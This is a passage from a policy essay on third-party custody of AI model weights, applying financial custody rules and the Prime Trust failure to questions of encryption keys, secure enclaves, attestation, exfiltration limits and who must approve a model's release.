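In 2020 Wyoming's banking regulator announced that it considered the state's trust companies to be qualified custodians. SEC staff replied sceptically and asked for public comment, according to Sidley Austin's *Investment Funds Update* (2025). They took no further action for almost five years. In 2023 the SEC asked whether it should instead narrow the meaning of "bank", for example to members of the Federal Reserve System, according to Independent Banker's *SEC permits trust companies to custody cryptoassets* (2025). Some advisers had already decided for themselves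 that their trust company qualified.

On September 30, 2025 the staff answered a request from Simpson Thacher with a no-action letter, which is a statement that the staff will not recommend enforcement against anyone who meets certain conditions. The law firm Dechert sets them out in detail. Before hiring a trust company, and every year afterwards, the adviser must make inquiries and have a reasonable basis for believing two things:

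- The state banking authority has authorised the company to hold crypto assets and the related cash.
- The company has written policies, which it follows, to protect the assets from theft, loss and misuse, including policies on private keys and cybersecurity. To judge this, the adviser must read the company's latest annual accounts and confirm that an independent accountant audited them. It must also read a recent internal control report and confirm that it contains an accountant's opinion that the safeguards work.

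The custody contract must require the company to keep the assets separate from its own. It must also forbid the company from lending or pledging them without the client's prior written consent, and any lending must be for the client's account. The adviser must tell clients about the material risks of using a trust company and reasonably conclude that using one is in their best interest.

The staff pointed to protections from state regulators, which license and examine the companies, restrict their activities and require minimum capital. It also pointed to the companies' own strong controls, such as keeping keys offline in "deep cold storage" and commissioning annual audits. The relief covers only crypto and the cash needed to trade it, and advisers with custody still need a surprise examination or an audit.

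Hester Peirce welcomed the end of what she called a guessing game. Her fellow commissioner Caroline Crenshaw objected that the letter let companies with less regulation and oversight guard investors' crypto (Alston & Bird, 2025). In a passage quoted in *SEC Opens the Vault*, by Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner (BCLP), she also called it "ill-advised", and probably unlawful, to make so large a change without public comment or economic analysis. The SEC is now following the ordinary procedure with its October 2026 proposal, which would also admit state trust companies and is open to public comment for 60 days from official publication.

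A weights law could follow a similar path, starting with a narrow, conditional permission for one kind of asset and moving to a permanent rule once regulators have some experience. But the 2025 conditions depend heavily on the adviser's own inquiries. That is reasonable when the adviser has a duty to its clients and can lose them. A laboratory choosing its own weights custodian would find a lax one most convenient, so a public authority would have to do the vetting.

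Timing would also be a problem. *SEC Proposed a Crypto Custody Framework for Investment Advisers and Regulated Funds* (2026) reports the SEC's concern that qualified custodians may not be available for a new crypto asset until many months after the asset appears. If a weights law required a qualified custodian from its first day, there would be none in business yet.

### Prime Trust, a custodian that failed

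Prime Trust, a state trust company in Nevada, failed two years before the staff's letter. It held dollars and crypto for other financial technology companies and their customers, and at its peak the group had over $3.8 billion. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware describes how the trouble began in *In re Prime Core Technologies Inc*. In 2018 Prime created a set of cold wallets. The next year it started moving its crypto to a platform run by Fireblocks, a security company, and by early 2020 it believed the move was complete. In January 2021 it mistakenly gave customers deposit addresses for one of the old wallets, and some customers sent crypto there.

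Prime found out in December 2021, when a customer asked to withdraw a large amount of ether, a cryptocurrency, and the main wallets did not hold enough. Employees traced the missing ether to the old wallet and discovered that the company could no longer open it.

Prime used customers' money to buy replacement crypto, according to a court filing described by The Nevada Independent. This seems to have shifted the shortfall from one set of customers to another. Blockworks' *Nevada regulator claims Prime Trust owes customers $85.7M in fiat alone* reported that by June 2023 Prime was only $861,000 short on crypto but owed customers $85.7 million in ordinary currency.

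Nevada's regulator ordered Prime to stop taking deposits on June 21, 2023, about eighteen months after Prime discovered the loss. The regulator had been watching Prime's solvency because a rival custodian, BitGo, was interested in buying the company. BitGo then withdrew. The regulator announced that Prime had failed to safeguard the assets in its custody and had breached its duties to clients (Williams 2023, *Nevada Financial Institutions Division Statement Regarding Prime Trust LLC*). According to Blockworks' *Nevada regulator says Prime Trust can’t meet withdrawal requests*, the regulator found that Prime already had a negative net worth of $12 million in March 2023. With Prime's consent, the regulator asked a state court to appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes over a failing company, and the court did so (Nevada Financial Institutions Division, *Court approves NFID petition to place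 Prime Trust LLC in receivership*). Prime filed for bankruptcy in August.

Customers who thought that a trust company was holding their property then had to prove it. Most of the companies that used Prime had signed a master agreement denying any fiduciary relationship, meaning any special duty of loyalty. Most had also accepted custody terms that let Prime invest customers' cash, reuse it as collateral or move it as Prime saw fit. James Brennan, a forensic accountant who testified for the bankruptcy plan's administrator, found that Prime had mixed its own money with customers' and appeared to have paid its running costs from accounts funded mostly by customers. Prime moved round sums between banks, and the bank statements didn't show why.

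In July 2025 the court ruled that the dollars and crypto belonged to the bankrupt companies. Prime had "hopelessly commingled" the assets, and no customer could trace their own. Even a trust would not have helped customers in that situation, so the court did not need to decide whether Prime had been a trustee. The ruling meant customers had to share what was left as general creditors, with their crypto claims valued at August 2023 prices.

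Some customers who had withdrawn their money also faced lawsuits. Lever's *Prime Core Ch. 11 Trust Seeks Return Of $2.1M In Transfers* (2025) reports that a trust pursuing claims for Prime's creditors sued to recover $2.1 million that Prime had paid out in the weeks before it filed for bankruptcy. The litigation was still going in July 2026, when SIFMA's *Motion of Amici Curiae for Leave to File a Brief* (2026) asked the court to hear outside groups in support of another defendant, the payments company Strike.

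An adviser that followed the 2025 conditions could not have accepted Prime's usual custody terms, because they gave Prime discretion over customers' cash. The conditions would have helped less with the lost wallet. An accountant preparing a control report might have discovered the loss, but only if the accountant had asked Prime to open wallets it thought it had retired. Withdrawing a small sum from each old wallet would have revealed the problem years earlier. A weights custodian could similarly test every key it holds, including those in reserve, by using each one to decrypt a small file.

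### Candidates for model weights

No institution is licensed to hold model weights yet. The table applies the financial tests to four kinds of institution that might hold them, and the entries are judgements by analogy.

| Candidate | Supervision and examination | Capital | Independence from the laboratory | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | None for this task | Ample | Poor | Unlikely to go bankrupt, but an outage could stop the model as well as the custody |
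| Government body | Legislature, courts and public auditors | Public funds | Good, though the government has interests of its own | Cannot go bankrupt; could lose its budget or its mandate |
| New licensed trust company | Whatever the licence requires | Small, unless the law sets a high minimum | Good at first; it would live on fees from a few laboratories | A real possibility |
| Group of institutions | Separate supervisors for each member | Spread among them | Good, if the members are unrelated | The others can continue, if the design allows for a missing member |

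A cloud company has the best technical case for being the custodian. It already stores the weights of many models, employs large security teams, and owns the chips on which the models run. It also has some experience keeping developers out. Amazon has told customers of Bedrock, its service for renting AI models, that it copies each supplier's model into accounts the supplier cannot enter. Amazon does this to keep customers' questions private, and the supplier still has the original, but the arrangement shows that a developer can sell the use of a model through machines it cannot access.

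The difficulty with cloud companies as custodians is their business ties to AI developers. In October 2025 Microsoft said that it held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. If Microsoft's shares carried proportional votes, it would be above the 25 percent at which the custody rule presumes control, and so would be a related person. Google's stake in Anthropic was about 14 percent in early 2025 and carried no votes, so it would have been well below that threshold. But Google also sells Anthropic computing power and competes with it. Both companies would fail the two-year test for business relationships, as they should, because a cloud company might lose one of its largest customers by refusing a release but would lose very little by approving one too readily.

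A cloud company also has both the model files and the chips, so its insiders could run a model as well as copy it. This makes it a sensible place to store encrypted weights but a poor place to keep the only decryption key.

A government custodian would not depend on a laboratory's business. Governments have long experience protecting secrets whose theft would be disastrous, and they can vet staff more thoroughly than private companies can. But governments are also customers for these models, and their armed forces and intelligence agencies may want versions without guardrails. A government may also become a shareholder. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, reports that President Trump has spoken favourably of the US government taking stakes in AI companies. A public custodian in the US would need a board that the president could not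 dismiss at will, and it is uncertain how far US law allows one.

A new trust company would be the closest copy of the financial model. It could do one job, have no models of its own, and accept rules that a large cloud company would fight. But with perhaps five laboratories as clients, it would lose about a fifth of its revenue if one left, and a laboratory could use that threat in every dispute. The law could remove the threat by having a regulator collect the fees and pay the custodian. The custodian's capital would serve mainly to keep it open and staffed through a bad year, because money can make up for a financial loss but can't undo the copying of a model.

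An ordinary custodian bank is another candidate. Banks already guard encryption keys for payment systems under their examiners' supervision. A bank could not run a frontier model or judge a technical request to release one, but if it held only a key, it would not have to run the model, and someone else could judge the request.

A group of unrelated institutions seems the best choice in principle, because no single member could release a model. But a group would be slow, and each member might assume that another had checked a request properly. The case for a group depends mostly on the dangers of government orders and of the custodian's own power, which the financial tests barely address.

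### When a government gives the orders

On June 12, 2026, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an export-control directive. It ordered the company to suspend access to two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The stated reasons were national security and a disputed flaw that might let adversaries get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. Because it was difficult to separate foreign users from American ones, the company cut off every customer.

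RUSI reports that tension eased after a G7 summit and that the White House and Anthropic began work on a framework for judging how serious such flaws are. Still, one letter had been enough to cut off all paying customers from a leading model.

The directive restricted the use of the models but did not require Anthropic to give the government the weights. A custodian would change little for orders of this kind, because the government can already stop a laboratory directly, but it might add some confusion. Suppose five people hold shares of a key, any three can unlock a model, and three of the five are foreign nationals. An order like the one in June would leave two people who could lawfully act, so even an all-American laboratory could not start its own model. A custodian would need to know its key holders' nationalities and have replacements ready.

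An order to hand over the weights, or to unlock a guardrail-free version for an agency, would be more dangerous. Such an order would now have to go to the laboratory, whose lawyers and engineers have strong reasons to resist or at least to talk. A custodian might have neither the money nor the motive to resist. It would be a single office with a list of keys, and a government that wanted quiet cooperation might well prefer to deal with it. A public custodian could be even less able to resist. One obvious candidate, the government's own centre for testing AI models, is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the June directive.

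The law could make compulsion harder by forbidding the custodian to obey any demand for weights without a court order, requiring it to tell the laboratory and a legislative committee about the demand at once, and giving both standing to object before any weights are transferred. Some companies already promise to resist government orders. Microsoft told European customers in 2025 that it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend their service. Such promises have some value, but a company often has to obey an order before it can challenge it in court, and a custodian that has handed over weights cannot get them back by winning the case.

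RUSI's complaint about US policy is also relevant here. An executive order of June 2026 provides for the government to preview certain models before anyone else, on a nominally voluntary basis, but the threshold that determines which models is classified. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but under a published statute. If a custodian must sometimes obey the state, the conditions under which it must do so should at least be public.

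### Whether the custodian becomes the danger

One obvious objection to third-party custody is that it concentrates the power it is meant to limit. The head of a laboratory can reach only that company's models, but if every laboratory used the same custodian, its head might be able to reach all of them. That person would be a better target for spies, bribes and blackmail than any laboratory executive is today. Custodians can also betray their customers' trust, as happened at both FTX, an exchange, and Prime, whose whole business was custody.

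The strength of the objection depends on what the custodian can do alone. A custodian with readable files and enough chips has everything the laboratory had. If it holds only a key, it can refuse a release, but its staff could not run the model without an accomplice at the company that stores the files. The power to refuse is still considerable, because a custodian could delay a product launch to extract a higher fee or please a competitor. The law would have to require the custodian to release weights within a fixed time once published conditions are met, and let the laboratory appeal if it does not.

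The other response is to split custody among several institutions. Cryptographers call this split knowledge. Each party holds part of a secret, and they can reconstruct it only by combining their parts. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a Chinese system that applies the idea to identity records. It links AI agents, programs that act on someone's behalf, to the people responsible for them. The Ministry of Public Security knows who the people are but not which agents they run. A second agency, the State Information Center, knows which agent belongs to which pseudonym but not who is behind it. To identify the person behind an agent, a legal authority has to compel both agencies separately.

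He and colleagues acknowledge that a state able to compel both agencies can defeat the split, since nothing in the mathematics prevents it. They say the same of secrets divided by cryptography when all the holders live under one government. They argue that the institutional split makes compulsion more visible, because an order to each agency leaves a record in two places. Some of them built the system, and they published this argument about its design before launch, without any measurements. The argument is still plausible because two unwilling offices are harder to silence than one, but a record helps only if someone outside the government eventually gets to read it.

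Dividing the holding between countries would offer more protection. If a release needed both an American and a Canadian institution, the US government could compel only the American one and would have to persuade the Canadian government about the other. But this would give Canada a veto over an American company's most valuable product. After the June directive, the US government seems very unlikely to accept that for the country's most capable models, and some US officials might treat giving a foreign institution part of a key as an export. Dividing the holding among institutions in one country, with different regulators and owners, seems more achievable. It would protect well against a corrupt custodian but only modestly against a determined government.

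Splitting also makes loss more likely. If both halves are needed, a single failure like Prime Trust's could make the model permanently inaccessible. The usual remedy is to create more shares than a release requires, so that the model can still be released if a holder is missing. A later section works through the arithmetic.

### Succession and insolvency

Prime's customers lost because nobody could tell which dollars belonged to whom. Weights would not raise that problem, because a laboratory could identify its files by their fingerprints within minutes. Getting them back might take much longer, because when a US company files for bankruptcy, an automatic stay generally stops others from taking property it holds without the court's permission. Prime's customers waited about two years, from the June 2023 order to the July 2025 ruling, for the court to approve a distribution, and a frontier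 model could become obsolete in that time.

Within weeks of the first order, a state court appointed an outside receiver to run Prime's daily operations, which was right for a failing trust company. But a weights custodian's receiver would gain control of whatever the custodian could unlock, without having passed the checks its staff had passed. Creditors would also press for anything that could raise money. A weights law should therefore keep weights and keys out of the custodian's bankrupt estate, bar the receiver from using them, and name in advance a licensed successor to take custody automatically.

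A laboratory can also go bankrupt, and its weights may then be its most valuable asset. The bankruptcy trustee must seek a good price for the creditors, and the highest bidder might have no interest in safeguards. The duty of custody would have to continue to apply to the weights after any sale, so that the buyer acquired only the right to use the model through the custodian. The same should apply in an ordinary takeover. Otherwise an executive who disliked the custodian could sell the model to a new company and run it from there.

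A laboratory might also dismiss a custodian for refusing its requests. The custody rule addresses a similar problem with accountants. An accountant who resigns or is dismissed must notify the SEC within four business days and explain any problem with the examination that contributed to the departure. A departing weights custodian could have the same duty, and its keys should keep working until the successor's do.

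The successor would need practice, so a few times a year it could use its reserve keys to restore a small encrypted test file without any of the first custodian's staff present.

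## Holding the keys instead of the files: how the lock could work

A custodian that holds a copy of a model can refuse every request for access to it, but as with escrow, nobody at the laboratory will need that copy while the laboratory keeps readable copies of its own.

The laboratory could keep the model's files in encrypted form while the custodian holds the key. A law could instead require the laboratory to hand over every copy and let the custodian run the model, but that would be more expensive because the custodian would need a data centre full of AI chips. The custodian's own staff could also misuse the model.

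### A small key for a large file

An encryption key is a random number that a program uses to scramble a file and later restore it. A key is usually 32 bytes long, which allows about 10^77 possible keys, so nobody can find the right one by trying them all.

The encrypted file needs much less protection than the key. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026), which describes a way to run models on small devices, assumes that a thief can easily obtain the encrypted model and relies on keeping the key out of reach. A laboratory's executives would likewise be able to copy the encrypted files but unable to run them without the key.

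Encryption alone is not custody. RAND, the American research institute, lists encrypting weights in storage and in transit as security controls. A laboratory can do both and still keep the key on its own servers, where an administrator can use it and the chief executive can tell the administrator to do so.

A custodian would normally use two layers of keys. Each version of a model gets its own data key, which encrypts the files. The custodian's master key encrypts the data keys and never leaves a hardware security module, a sealed device that can use a key without revealing it. To replace the master key, the custodian only has to re-encrypt the 32-byte data keys, not the terabytes of weights. A leaked data key exposes only one version of one model, but it is harder to fix than replacing the master key. Changing the data key afterwards does not help, because anyone with the leaked key and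 an old encrypted copy can still open that copy.

### How a machine gets the key

A machine in the laboratory's data centre needs the data key to run the model. If the custodian sent the key to an engineer, it would immediately lose control of the model, so it has to send the key to the machine in a form that nobody at the laboratory can read.

A secure enclave makes this possible: it is a part of a computer that the hardware seals off from the rest of the machine, including the operating system, and from the people who administer it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) explains that both ordinary processors and some AI chips, such as NVIDIA's H100, now have enclaves, which use keys built into the hardware to encrypt any data leaving the processor. An administrator who copied the machine's memory would get scrambled data. The industry calls this confidential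 computing, which *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) defines as protecting data while it is in use, not only in storage or transit.

An enclave will run any software loaded into it, including a program that writes the decrypted weights to a disk. The custodian therefore needs to check which software the enclave is running before it sends the key. It does this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a report that identifies the software by its measurement, a short fingerprint that changes completely if anyone alters a line of the code.

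NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the exchange for a company that wants to run its model on somebody else's premises. With a weights custodian in charge of the key, it would go roughly like this:

1. A program inside an enclave encrypts the finished weights. The laboratory stores the encrypted files, and the custodian keeps the master key.
2. The custodian records the measurement of each program that may run the model, and the hardware and settings it requires.
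3. The laboratory starts one of those programs in an enclave on its own machines.
4. The custodian's key-release service sends the enclave a random number that it will never use again.
5. The processor and the AI chips return signed reports that contain the measurement and the random number.
6. The service checks the signatures and compares the reports with its records. It refuses the key if the software differs, if a security feature is off, or if the manufacturer has revoked the hardware's certificate.
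7. The service encrypts the data key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it.
8. The service logs the model, the machine, the program and the time.
9. The enclave decrypts the weights in its protected memory and starts answering users.

As long as the hardware works and no earlier copy has survived, nobody can make a new readable copy of the weights without the custodian, not even a chief executive who has every password in the company. The SEC's "possession or control" test would require this once adapted to weights. Copied files are encrypted and unreadable without the key. Rewriting the program to save the weights to a disk changes its measurement, so the service does not release the key. Replaying last week's report from an approved program fails because the random number is out of date. Forwarding a fresh report from a genuine enclave also fails, because the key comes back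 in a form that only that enclave can read.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* calls the body that runs the service a key-release authority. This body keeps the approved measurements and the record of releases but does not, by default, administer the machines. NVIDIA assumes a commercial deal in which the model's owner writes the release policy to protect the model from a customer. Under a custody law, the lock would restrain the owner, so someone else would have to write the policy.

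### What companies have built

In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of AI, and the startup Mithril Security built a working enclave for this purpose. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a scenario in which an "AI custodian" has a powerful model and an "AI borrower" wants to run it on its own machines. The prototype hid the weights from the borrower, gave the custodian a trustworthy count of the computing the borrower used, and included an off-switch that the borrower could not remove. The institute suggested that the United States could, for example, lease models to its allies this way.

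The prototype's code is public and builds on an open-source tool that the security firm Quarkslab had audited. The institute said the prototype was not necessarily ready to deploy, partly because it ran on Intel's ordinary processors, which are slow for AI, and partly because certain attacks on the hardware still needed countermeasures. It gave no figure for the slowdown. Under a custody law, the laboratory that trained the model would take the borrower's role.

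In September 2026 OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing, released a more complete design called the Weight Custody Manifest. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that customers increasingly want to run valuable models on infrastructure they control, which leaves the model's builder with a contract and no technical way to enforce it. The manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the software measurements and hardware evidence that a machine must present to unlock them. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, writes that the builder and a custodian both sign the policy, and the custodian runs the key-release service.

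The manifest must also already be on the service's own list. Someone who presents a different manifest gets no key, even if its signatures are valid. This matters for custody because a laboratory's executives could presumably obtain the laboratory's signing key.

In a small demonstration by Siddique, the service released a placeholder key to the approved program and refused it to a modified one because the modified program's measurement was not on the accepted list. The software also passes all 91 checks in the public test suite. These checks show that the logic works, but they use simulated hardware evidence and omit the cryptographic verification of AI chips, so the hardware needs a separate test. According to Pogorelec, OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in two commercial clouds. Neither account gives a figure for the slowdown, though most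 of it would come from the enclave, not the manifest.

The manifest also covers the period after a key is released. The enclave could otherwise use the key indefinitely, so the design requires it to renew its permission at set intervals, and to stop serving and wipe the key if it fails to. The interval is a compromise between reliability and quick withdrawal. If the enclave renews once a day, the laboratory can keep the model running through a short fault at the custodian, but the model might also run for another 24 hours after the custodian withdraws permission. Renewing every five minutes would make withdrawal almost immediate, but every brief outage at the custodian would also stop the model. Siddique cautions that the reference software cannot by itself guarantee that a real machine has erased the key from its memory.

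OPAQUE's design takes effect when the weights leave the builder's servers, and the builder keeps its original. A custody law would need much the same mechanism, but the weights would have to be encrypted before the builder had a readable original to keep.

### What the approved software may do

A measurement shows that a program is the one the custodian approved, but not that the custodian was right to approve it. The Agentic AI Foundation article points out that if the approved program has a function that exports the weights, running it inside the enclave does not remove that function. NVIDIA likewise says its design does not protect against malicious software supplied by the model's owner. This gap is minor in NVIDIA's commercial setting, because the owner has no reason to steal its own model. It is the main risk for a weights custodian, because the laboratory would write most of the software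 the custodian has to approve.

Somebody outside the laboratory must therefore read the code and be able to confirm that it is the code that runs. Reproducible builds help with the confirmation, because anyone who compiles the same source code gets exactly the same program. A reviewer can compile the code independently and compare the program's measurement with the one in the attestation report. The Canadian AI company Cohere is trying something similar to reassure its customers. Kerner (2026) reported in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that the company runs its models in enclaves so that even Cohere cannot see customers' data, and plans to publish all of the serving software so that independent auditors can check that the software does not log or export anything. A custody law would hide a laboratory's weights from the laboratory instead of customers' data, but the review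 would be much the same.

The approved software can also restrict how people use the model. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it, and the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation). A custodian could add the content filters and the usage log to that list. An executive who wanted to run the model without them would have to ask the custodian for a key for a different program. This arrangement is the closest equivalent to delivery versus payment, which lets an adviser trade a client's shares but not take them. Unlike a lock on the files alone, it covers private use of a guardrail-free model as well as copying.

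Under this arrangement, the laboratory could no longer change its serving software whenever it liked. Engineers may want to update it several times a week, and each update has a new measurement for the custodian to approve. Taking a month over each review would hold up the laboratory too much, but the review would be useless if the custodian approved everything within the hour. Splitting the software in two would help. A small, rarely changing part would handle the keys and everything that leaves the enclave, and the custodian would review it closely. The rest could change freely inside the enclave, as long as it could send data out only through the reviewed part.

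### Thirteen minutes or a hundred days

Even careful reviewers miss things, so it makes sense to limit how much data can leave the enclave. Model weights are far larger than most secrets. A trillion weights stored at one byte each, which is common for compressed serving copies, take up about one terabyte. A connection that carries 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) a second would transfer the whole model in a little over 13 minutes. If a device at the edge of the system let out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, the transfer would take 100 days.

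At about six bytes a word, a cap of 10 gigabytes a day still allows around 1.7 billion words, enough to send a million people 1,700 words each. It would suit a model that the laboratory uses only internally. A public service with hundreds of millions of users would need a much higher total, but giving each group of machines its own allowance would be a mistake. If 100 groups had 10 gigabytes each, a program could send out the whole model in a day by sending a different hundredth from each group.

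A thief could also shrink the file. Rounding each weight to half a byte would cut the 100 days to 50, and the model would usually still work fairly well. The cap therefore gives time to notice a steady leak, but only if someone outside the laboratory is watching. The laboratory must also be unable to raise the cap, because that power would count as custody, just as the power to change access permissions does.

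A cap does not protect the key, which is only 32 bytes long and can be written down as 64 letters and digits. Anyone with the key and a copy of the encrypted files would have the model, so the key must never exist in readable form outside the custodian's sealed device and the enclaves. A cap also does not prevent copying through ordinary answers, since ten gigabytes of text is a lot of training material. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* notes that someone who sends a model enough queries can work out some information about its weights or structure, and that distillation might recreate much of what it can do.

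### How much slower the model runs

Most published measurements of enclaves come from models much smaller than those a custody law would cover. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) tested Llama 2, Meta's openly available model, in three sizes from 7 to 70 billion weights, using enclaves on Intel processors. Throughput, the text produced per second, fell by less than 10 percent, and delays grew by less than 20 percent. A laboratory that lost 10 percent of its throughput would need about 11 percent more machines to serve the same customers, which is expensive at this scale but hardly prohibitive.

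Frontier models run on AI chips, where the slowdown from encryption depends more on how the software is arranged. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey, describes tests on NVIDIA's H100 in which the main bottleneck was the connection between the ordinary processor and the AI chip, because the machine has to encrypt and authenticate everything that crosses it. Throughput dropped substantially, particularly when the machine handled many requests together, which is how laboratories make a popular model affordable. The weights need to cross only once if they fit in the AI chips' own memory. But an H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a terabyte of weights would need at least 13 chips, which would also have to encrypt the traffic among themselves.

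There is no good public figure for a model with a trillion weights, and somebody should measure one before a duty is written into law. The signs are reasonably encouraging. Microsoft sells an enclave service for AI models, and Anthropic has published a design for one. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* cites both as evidence that running language models in enclaves is becoming practical.

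### Locks that do not need an enclave

Two older ideas would let a custodian keep control without relying on a sealed chip. The first is to compute on encrypted data. A machine can multiply encrypted weights by a user's input and produce an encrypted answer without having the key. This would be close to ideal for custody, because the laboratory could run the model on any hardware, and the custodian, as the only key holder, could cut off use at any moment by refusing to decrypt the answers. However, computing this way is commonly a thousand or more times slower, and at a thousand times, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take nearly three hours. Google DeepMind judges these methods still inefficient at the scale of large language models. The custodian would also have to decrypt every answer, and so could read them all unless the design included a second layer of encryption for the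 user.

The second idea is to split the model. A neural network processes its input in layers, so the laboratory could hold the first half of the layers and the custodian the second half. Neither could run the model alone, and no encryption would be needed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists shared governance of a model among the field's unsolved technical problems and describes many of the tools in its catalogue as hypothetical.

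Splitting is at least fast enough to consider. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a split model needs a round trip between the two sites for each token. If the sites are 500 kilometres apart, light in an optical fibre takes about 5 milliseconds to make the round trip. A model that writes 100 tokens a second spends 10 milliseconds on each, so the delay would slow it to about 67 tokens a second, which users might not notice.

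The main weakness of splitting a model between a laboratory and a custodian is security. In 2018 a team at DeepMind tested how much retraining it takes to replace a missing part of a model, using image classifiers and game-playing programs. The difficulty depended more on which part was missing than on how many weights it contained. Those models were tiny by today's standards, so the results are weak evidence about frontier models, but they are still worrying for custody. A laboratory has the training data, chips and engineers, so it is better placed than anyone else to recreate the custodian's half. The custodian would also need half a data centre, which defeats the purpose of giving it only a key.

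### Trusting the hardware

With enclaves, the custodian no longer has to trust the laboratory's administrators, but it has to trust the chip makers. Whoever controls a manufacturer's signing keys could certify an ordinary computer as an enclave, and the custodian's service would send it the decryption key. Under the financial definition of custody, a manufacturer colluding with the laboratory would have authority to obtain possession of the weights, even if it never used that authority. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes the commercial products as essentially collaborations between chip makers and cloud operators, so the custodian would depend on the operators too.

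The chips are also imperfect. NVIDIA does not claim that its design protects against physical attacks, side channels (information that leaks indirectly from a working machine), flaws in the software inside the enclave, or a corrupt administrator at the key-release authority. Pogorelec notes that researchers have documented physical attacks on this kind of hardware, and that a valid signature looks the same whether the signing key is still in the chip or an attacker has extracted it.

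These weaknesses matter more for custody than for most uses of confidential computing. A bank that rents an enclave from a cloud company worries about a few dishonest technicians, whereas a laboratory could have the chips in its own building for years and employs some of the best hardware engineers in the world. The simplest precaution is to put the machines in a building that someone else runs, where laboratory staff cannot be alone with them. A cloud company is better suited to running that building than to holding the key, provided the laboratory could not persuade it to ignore tampering.

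Better chips would help eventually. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks everything that goes in or out. If somebody tried to open the enclosure, it would wipe its secrets, including the key that signs its reports, and could permanently disable the AI chip. The chip's owner, a group of states, or anyone in between, including a custodian, could set the rules that the second processor enforces. But nobody sells such a chip, and Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues say in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that it needs several years of research.

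### Why training is harder to lock than serving

Serving a model involves reading the same file repeatedly, but training changes the weights at every step. A long run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, and there is no finished file to encrypt until the last one. By then, the software has saved many checkpoints, any of which would be worth stealing.

One way to handle the checkpoints is public-key encryption, which encrypts data with a key that anyone may have and decrypts it with a second key that only the custodian would hold. The training program could then encrypt each checkpoint as it saved it, without needing the custodian's approval.

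The custodian would have to release the key whenever the training program needed a checkpoint back. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or roughly one every three hours. After many of these, a run has to restart from its last checkpoint, and thousands of expensive chips stand idle until it does. Because a committee can't meet that often, the custodian's service would have to release the key automatically to the same program, on approved hardware, for the same run, and call in people only when something had changed.

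*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that training a model takes many teams and leaves many people with access to the weights. It considers enclaves suitable in principle for every stage of a model's life, but says that using them for training requires bigger changes to the infrastructure and makes it harder for engineers to debug and train. NVIDIA counts it as a benefit of its enclaves that ordinary debugging tools cannot look inside, but the same feature hinders engineers trying to find out why a training run has gone wrong.

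Researchers present a similar problem on a smaller scale, because each experiment has its own code and a custodian could not review hundreds of new programs a day. It could instead approve one outer program that runs any researcher's code inside the enclave and lets out only small results, such as charts and test scores. At 10 megabytes a day, a researcher would need more than 270 years to take out a terabyte. This would hinder some work, especially research that depends on moving weights freely between tools. A law might have to let laboratories do that work on older or smaller models.

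A custodian could also begin with a less demanding role. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, suggests that developers commit every checkpoint cryptographically to at least one independent body. The developer would send a fingerprint of each checkpoint and keep the checkpoint itself. An outsider would then know that the checkpoint existed, though this would not stop anyone from copying the model.

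Model locking is the most ambitious published answer to the training problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe chips that encrypt the weights during training, so that no readable weights ever leave the hardware. An outside body, such as a regulator or a treaty organisation, would issue the keys that let authorised chips run the finished model, and the design could require several parties to agree before it issued them. This would solve the problem of copies made before the custodian took over, but it would require changes to the chips themselves. Al Ramiah and colleagues expect the research to take between one and five years. There is no prototype yet, so any slowdown has not been measured.

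Researchers could still train and test the model on the locked chips, so model locking does not prevent the laboratory itself from misusing the model internally, as Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge. This limit matters more here than the wait. They designed the mechanism to stop theft and premature release, so they can accept the limit and suggest restrictions on training to compensate. A custodian meant to restrain the laboratory's own executives could not accept it, and would have to treat running a model inside the company as a release like any other. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a similar rule, under which every AI system must join an approved list before it is deployed, even within the company.

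## Approving each release: who must agree

A key-release service can check automatically that a machine is running an approved program, but people have to decide whether a researcher needs a version of the model without guardrails or whether another company should receive a copy. The law has to specify who these people are and how many must agree. US fund regulation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1940s.

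### Two people at the vault

Rule 17f-2 under the Investment Company Act of 1940 covers investment funds that keep custody of their own securities. A fund that stores its securities in a bank's vault still has custody if its directors, officers, employees or agents can withdraw them by giving the bank a receipt.

The full text appears in eCFR's *Custody of investments by registered management investment company*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The fund must put its securities in a vault at a bank or another supervised company, physically apart from everyone else's. Access then works as follows:

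- The fund's board passes a resolution naming the people who may have access. It can name at most five, all of them officers or responsible employees.
- At least two of them must go to the vault together, and one of the two must be an officer.
- Anyone who deposits or withdraws securities signs a numbered form. It gives the date and time, the certificate numbers, the purpose of a withdrawal and the name of any recipient.
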